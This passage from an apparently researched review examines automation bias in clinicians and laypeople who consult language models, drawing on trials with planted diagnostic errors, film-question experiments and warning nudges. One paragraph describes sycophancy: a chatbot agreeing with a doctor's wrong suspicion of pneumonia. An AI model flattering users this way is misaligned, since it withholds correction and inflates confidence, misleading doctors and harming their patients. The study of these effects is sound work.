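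Most participants asked for advice when it was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups of Qazi's trial consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, the 23-point gap on the altered cases becomes about 33 points among those who consulted it. In the film experiments, participants with optional advice asked for it on 76% to 91% of questions, and less often when money was at stake.

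Experiments 3 and 4 of that series were almost identical except that the advice was optional in one and automatic in the other, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether having the choice protects people. Without money at stake, people answered 11% of questions correctly with optional advice and 7% with automatic advice. With money at stake, they answered 16% and 14% correctly. All four figures are far below the 27% or 28% that people managed alone, so the choice protected them very little. However, the comparison is between separate experiments, and people who know their subject might use the choice better than people guessing about films.

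When people consult an AI may matter more than whether they can choose to consult it. In the skin experiment, people deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view, as in the older experiments on legal judgments and X-rays. Even physicians deferred more, and showing language-model explanations first had a particularly strong effect. A doctor who consults a chatbot only after settling on a diagnosis may therefore defer less than one whose software shows a suggestion first.

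Real consultations might also protect doctors from automation bias, because the patient can contradict the computer. Most randomized evidence uses static written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested, in real care, whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The classifier did little better than chance (P = 0.81), and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

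The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It is evidence against wholesale copying. But if the chatbot mostly reached the same conclusions the physicians would have, the notes would not show whether they had followed it, and a few adopted errors would be too rare for the classifier to find. Measuring automation bias would require identifying the consultations in which the chatbot was wrong.

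### Open-ended answers

Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct, or concern questions with no agreed answer. An ECG label is either right or wrong, but a page of diagnostic reasoning may contain the right diagnosis, an error about a drug interaction and an unnecessary test.

It isn't clear whether longer answers make the bias larger or smaller. A long answer gives readers more claims to accept without checking, and the correct claims may make the wrong ones more believable. But it also gives readers more chances to notice a mistake. In Qazi's trial, the adjusted loss was 18 points for the leading diagnosis and 14 for the reasoning as a whole, which suggests that physicians could adopt the wrong diagnosis and still do some of the surrounding work properly. No experiment here compares a short answer with a long one that contains the same error.

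Wang and colleagues report that language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. We cannot treat those figures as rates of automation bias without knowing how many errors clinicians make when they write the documents themselves.

Scoring is also less straightforward. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 medical students to rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The ratio of 2.5 improvements per deterioration falls between those in Friedman's and Westbrook's older studies of text-based systems, but here a deterioration can mean that a student ranked the right diagnosis lower without abandoning it. The weakest students gained the most, but this may partly be because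 they were unlucky the first time, and the study had no control group to rule that out.

Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better.

Unlike older aids, language models converse with their users and tend to agree with them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects pneumonia and mentions this to the chatbot, which agrees. The doctor would have been wrong alone too, so neither a comparison with the unaided baseline nor a count of negative consultations shows any harm. But the doctor has missed the correction that a more independent adviser might have given, and may act on the added confidence. Sycophancy could therefore make measured automation bias smaller while making the advice worse.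 Experiments with prepared recommendations, like Qazi's and most of the film experiments, cannot detect this because participants had no way to influence what the model wrote.

### Rare errors and hard ones

Research on older automation suggests that people check a highly reliable system less, so as language models improve, people can be expected to accept a larger share of the remaining errors. The language-model experiments hardly test this, because the advice was wrong in half the cases that one of Qazi's groups saw, in 62% of the GPT-5-mini test questions and in nearly 90% of the stored answers about films. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people would give up answering "I don't know" to the same degree if the advice were usually right. They might do so more readily, and they would have better reason to rely on the advice.

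A larger effect per error doesn't always mean more total harm. For example, a model that is wrong in 10% of cases and adds 12 wrong decisions per 100 errors would cause 12 extra wrong decisions over 1,000 cases. A more accurate model that is wrong in 2% of cases but adds 30 wrong decisions per 100 errors would cause 6. In an experiment that included only wrong advice, the second model would appear more dangerous.

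The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In the GPT-5-mini study, the model was wrong on 31% of the main test questions, but on only 8.9% of the questions was the model wrong and a majority of people right. People working without help would have failed on about seven in ten of the model's errors anyway. On such questions the risk ratio cannot exceed about 1.4, even if people always follow the advice. As models improve, the risk ratio against unaided people could fall towards 1 simply because people can no longer answer the questions the model gets wrong.

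The study had no experts, who would have more right answers to lose. Qazi and colleagues wanted their planted errors to be ones a trained doctor could identify, which is sensible in a test of whether doctors are paying attention. But a trained doctor may not be able to identify a model's own mistakes. The film experiments used natural errors, but on questions where most people had little knowledge to check them against.

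GPT-5-mini's reported confidence was similar for its right and wrong answers, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance at distinguishing between them. Showing participants this confidence would not have helped them find the model's errors in the way that low suspicion scores may have helped Taib's mammogram readers.

### The cost of checking

Language models can lower or raise what Lyell and Coiera call verification complexity. A model that points to the right paragraph in a long document saves the reader a search, and the reader can check the paragraph in seconds. If a model summarizes the document without saying where its claims come from, the reader may have to read the whole document to check them, and the summary then saves work only if the reader trusts it without checking.

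Xu and colleagues saw both patterns when they examined individual responses. The AI's suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. On tedious tasks, some participants used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. This analysis was qualitative, and the researchers did not vary the effort of checking while holding the advice constant.

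The film experiments varied the reward for being right. In experiment 4, where everyone in the AI groups saw advice from the same stored set, offering money for correct answers doubled the share of answers they got right from 7% to 14%. People can apparently override a language model more often when they have a reason to, but 14% is only half the share that people got right without the model. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up the answers, so the gain may have come from checking or just from greater suspicion of the advice.

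*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that tried to show physicians which of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations to check. The 72 AI-trained physicians each evaluated six cases, again with planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

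Both groups saw errors, so the trial measures the effect of the warnings, not the size of the bias. The gain could come from rejecting bad recommendations, accepting good ones more readily, or both. Planted errors also favor this kind of warning, because three other models can probably recognize a mistake that a researcher inserted but may share one that ChatGPT makes on its own. In that case, the physician would see a green light beside the wrong diagnosis.
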